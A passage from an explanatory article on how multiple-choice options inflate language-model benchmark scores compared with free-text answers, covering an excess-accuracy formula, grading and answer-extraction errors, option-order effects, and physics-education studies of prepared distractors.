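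E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k

A_MC is the accuracy with options and A_FT is the accuracy on free-text answers. The same formula can be written as

E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k]

The expression in square brackets is the know-or-guess score with p = A_FT, so E is the accuracy beyond free-text knowledge and blind guessing.

Suppose a model scores 90% with four options and 55% without. Blind guessing on the questions it missed would raise the 55% to 66.25%, so E is 0.90 − 0.6625, or about 0.24. Guessing therefore accounts for about 11 of the 35 points between the formats, and ordinary elimination probably doesn't fully explain the other 24. If the model keeps all the answers it already had right, it must get 78% of the remaining questions right to reach 90%. Ruling out two of the three distractors every time and then guessing would get it only 50% of them.

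E can't exceed (1 − A_FT)(1 − 1/k), so its ceiling is lower for models with higher accuracy without options. The ceiling is 34 points for the model in the example but only 17 for o3 with four options. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so among them E mostly reflects how low they scored without them. This helps explain why the three reasoning models with the highest E all had fewer than 14 billion parameters. Raman and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Dividing E by its ceiling would make models easier to compare, and gives 70% in the example.

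### How models use the options

Raman and colleagues found that picking the option nearest to the model's own result explained only about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without them. Even that figure may be too high, because if the researchers counted every case in which the correct option was nearest to the model's free answer, coincidence alone would produce about 25% with four options. Among models without special training in reasoning, the share ranged from 18% for Qwen2.5-14B to 86% for Gemma 3 12B.

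Clues in the options also explain only part of the gain. Qwen3-32B did best in the choices-only test, scoring 13 points above random guessing, though the margin was much larger on some benchmarks. All but one of the reasoning models scored over 80% on PIQA, which has two options per question, without seeing the stems. But a gap of 30 points or more generally requires using the stem and the options together, for example by testing each option against the conditions in the question.

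The two-stage format gives more direct evidence of this. To be cautious, Raman and colleagues made two corrections that, for most models, reduce the measured advantage of seeing the options early. They counted a question as correct if the model got it right in either free response or the two-stage format, and they subtracted each model's gain in the choices-only test from its ordinary multiple-choice score. All but one of the models they compared still did better when the options came first.

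That comparison left out most reasoning models because they reason again when the options appear and can test each one, so the format no longer separates reasoning from selection. Qwen3 models were included because their reasoning can be switched off for the final choice. With it off, they gained more from seeing the options early than any of the models without special training in reasoning. For the other reasoning models, the researchers sometimes replaced the correct option with "none of the above" at the second stage, and most scores fell by 2 to 15 points compared with ordinary multiple choice.

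"Exploitation" is a loaded term for using the options, because some of the help they give is legitimate. A model that knows the subject may still need them to see whether the answer should be in joules or kilowatt-hours, or written as a fraction or a decimal. Reasoning also seems to help models more with the question than with clues in the options. Balepur and colleagues tested 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and found that reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 when the question was included, but in only 15 when the model saw the options alone.

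### How grading can widen the gap

E is only as reliable as the free-text score it uses. Raman and colleagues graded free answers with a program that rounds the reference to the number of decimal places in the model's answer and penalises extra digits. If the reference is 3.14, the program accepts 3.1 but rejects 3.142, even though a model with that result could easily pick 3.14 from a list. The program also can't recognise paraphrases. Restricting the comparison to questions whose reference answer the program can process reduces the problem, but the program may still fail to process some correct responses.

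Even moderate grading errors can distort E substantially. Suppose the model in the earlier example really answered 65% of the questions correctly, but the program accepted only 55%. The true E would be 16 points instead of 24, so grading errors would account for a third of the apparent exploitation.

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, show how large this effect can be with a cruder grader. They tested four models on 1,140 MMLU questions and matched free answers to the options in two ways. In the first, the model that wrote the answer also chose the matching option. In the second, a program checked whether the answer and an option were identical or one contained the other, then looked for the option closest in meaning. The last two columns of the table compare these methods when the model was not told to reason step by step.

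| Model | Reasoning, options first | Reasoning, options afterwards | No reasoning prompt, model matches | No reasoning prompt, program matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1% | 85.8% | 81.6% | 46.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 83.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.3% | 70.4% | 68.5% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.6% | 59.7% | 59.4% | 37.4% |

Changing the matching method lowered scores by 22 to 38 points, about as much as removing the options did for the large models in Raman and colleagues' study. Part of this drop comes from answers that the program couldn't assign to any option, which counted as wrong. The program Raman and colleagues used works differently and handles more suitable questions, so its error rate is probably much lower. But a gap of 30 or 40 points between formats is not by itself evidence that a model depends on the options.

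When the models were told to reason, delaying the options lowered their scores by only 0 to 6 points. That is much less than the 24 points in the worked example, where E is the predicted loss if the model can only guess when its own answer is wrong. In practice, a model can do better than guess at the second stage by choosing a nearby answer or ruling out options. The two studies also used different questions, and Hanna and Feng tested only small models, so their result doesn't rule out a larger effect in models that reason at length.

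It is also uncertain whether stronger models gain more from options. In Raman and colleagues' study, the largest models had the largest gaps. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, the news study described earlier, found the opposite when it used the most favourable of three graders for the free answers. Options added an average of 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 for GPT-4o mini. The gap also varied by language and reached 32 points for GPT-5 in Arabic.

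### When the letter doesn't match the answer

In the two-stage format, a model can work out the correct answer and still lose the point by picking the wrong letter. Raman and colleagues report that this happened after 0.8% of correct free answers for Llama 3 8B and 9.3% for Llama 3 70B, but 40% for Qwen2.5-72B and 67.5% for Qwen2.5-32B. Picking at random from four letters would fail 75% of the time, so Qwen2.5-32B's choices depended little on its free answers. The researchers therefore gave credit for a correct answer in either format. Otherwise, they would have mistaken many of these errors for a benefit of seeing the options early.

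*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) examined the internal workings of models and found that they select an option's content soon after reading the last option, but connect it to a letter only just before answering. This suggests that an error in the second step can produce the wrong letter even when the model has selected the right content.

The order of the options can also affect which one a model matches to its written answer, even though it reasoned without seeing them. Hanna and Feng kept each model's written answer fixed and reordered the options. On MMLU, the model's choice changed at least once for 13% of the questions with GPT-4.1 mini and for 49% with Llama 3.1 8B. Compared with ordinary multiple choice, the two-stage format made GPT-4.1 mini's choices more stable on MMLU but Llama's less stable on ARC.

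A scoring program may fail to find the model's choice in its response, even when that choice is right. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, tested this with eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Human annotators read 1,000 responses to MMLU questions and marked which option each one chose, or that it gave no valid answer. The researchers compared these labels with the results from two kinds of program, one that searches for fixed patterns such as "The answer is C" and xFinder, a language model trained to extract the chosen option. The table gives each program's agreement with the annotators as Cohen's kappa.

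| | Prescribed answer format | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| xFinder, larger version | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Two human annotators | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Extraction became less reliable when models reasoned before answering, which is also when the two-stage format is most useful. The patterns found no answer in 8.2% of the reasoned responses across all questions, and in 11.3% of those on science and mathematics. The apparent benefit of reasoning therefore depended on the extraction method. Reasoning step by step scored no better than answering in the prescribed format when the patterns extracted the answers (57.6% against 57.7%), but it scored higher when xFinder did (60.3% against 58.0%).

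xFinder makes errors of its own. One response reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe but ended with "B. Africa", and xFinder failed to mark the answer as invalid. Molfese and colleagues then built 1,000 responses whose reasoning contradicted the final answer, and the larger version of xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them. It sometimes also answered the question itself. When the researchers gave it ambiguous responses that supported no single option, it still chose one in 15 to 59% of the MMLU cases, and about 70% of those choices were correct.

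A matcher in the two-stage format could also turn a vague free answer into a correct choice if it sees the question. Showing it only the written answer and the options would make this harder. If the model had to give a clearly marked answer before the options appear, researchers could also check whether its final choice agrees with that answer.

### Physics students and prepared options

Research on students shows that multiple choice can sometimes come close to free response. In *Can Free-Response Questions Be Approximated by Multiple-Choice Equivalents?*, Lin and Singh (2016) gave two physics questions to students in two similar introductory courses. One class of 153 wrote free answers, and the other, of 185, chose from five options. The wrong options came from earlier research on students' mistakes.

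A shorter paper on the same experiment, *Can Multiple-Choice Questions Simulate Free-Response Questions?* (2016), includes the friction question. An object weighing 20,000 N rests on a 25° slope, and students must find the friction force holding it there. Friction must balance the part of the weight that pulls the object down the slope, 20,000 × sin 25°, or about 8,460 N. Many students instead calculate the largest force friction could provide, 16,308 N, which was one of the options. In the free-response class, 46% gave this answer, and 42% of the multiple-choice class chose it.

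The prepared options covered 84% of the free answers to the friction question and 88% for the other question, about the force on a roller coaster cart passing over a hump. Most students who made a mistake would therefore have found their own result among the options and had no sign that it was wrong.

| | Correct in free response | Expected with guessing among five options | Correct with options |
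|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 28% | 42% | 34% |
| Roller coaster | 14% | 31% | 28% |

Options helped the students less than blind guessing would have. E is −8 points for the friction question and −3 for the roller coaster question. Students who didn't know the answer evidently often chose a tempting distractor instead of guessing at random. Different students answered with and without options, and the class with options scored slightly higher on a general physics test, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

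The match was weaker for individual mistakes. On the roller coaster question, 9% of the free answers treated the force as equal to the cart's weight, but 29% of the students with options chose that answer. Seeing the options may have made this simple mistake more attractive.

Lin and Singh also measured how well a multiple-choice score would reflect the partial credit students earned for their written work. They matched each free-response answer to an option and marked it right or wrong. The correlation between these marks and the partial-credit scores was 0.89 for the friction question but only 0.48 for the roller coaster question. When they gave partial credit for the better distractors, the correlations rose to about 0.93 and 0.95, partly because the credit for each option followed the same marking scheme as the written answers. No student answered the same question in both formats, so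 the correlations don't show what the free-response students would have chosen from a list.

### When recognising an answer can stand in for producing it

Recognition is a fair substitute when checking an option takes about the same knowledge as finding the answer. To confirm that 8,460 N is right, a student has to work out the same balance of forces as in free response. But checking an option for the cubic equation at the start of this section takes only simple arithmetic.

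Writing tasks can also be easier to judge than to do. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could write as people in a particular setting might have written between 1831 and 1930. They gave the models' low-scoring free answers back to them as distractors. The reasoning models could usually tell that these answers were weak, so the researchers decided not to use multiple choice. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports a similar difference in models that had been pruned, or made smaller by removing some of their parameters. Across three models and two sets of questions, pruning damaged free answers more than the ability to recognise the right option.

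The distractors also need to include the mistakes that test takers make. Lin and Singh could draw on years of research into student errors, but a list written for students may not contain a language model's wrong result, and a model that doesn't find its result among the options would know it had made an error. Collecting wrong answers from many models, as in the multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH, produces distractors closer to the mistakes models make, although any one model may still make a different mistake.

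A benchmark maker can check both conditions on a sample of questions by collecting free answers, grading them with a verified matcher and comparing the scores with those from ordinary multiple choice. If E is close to zero and the models rank in the same order, grading by letter is adequate and cheaper for the remaining questions. If E is large, the two-stage format can help show whether the gain comes from reasoning with the options, but only if researchers report the model's written answer and its final choice separately. If the real task involves choosing from a fixed list, multiple choice measures that ability more faithfully than free answers do.
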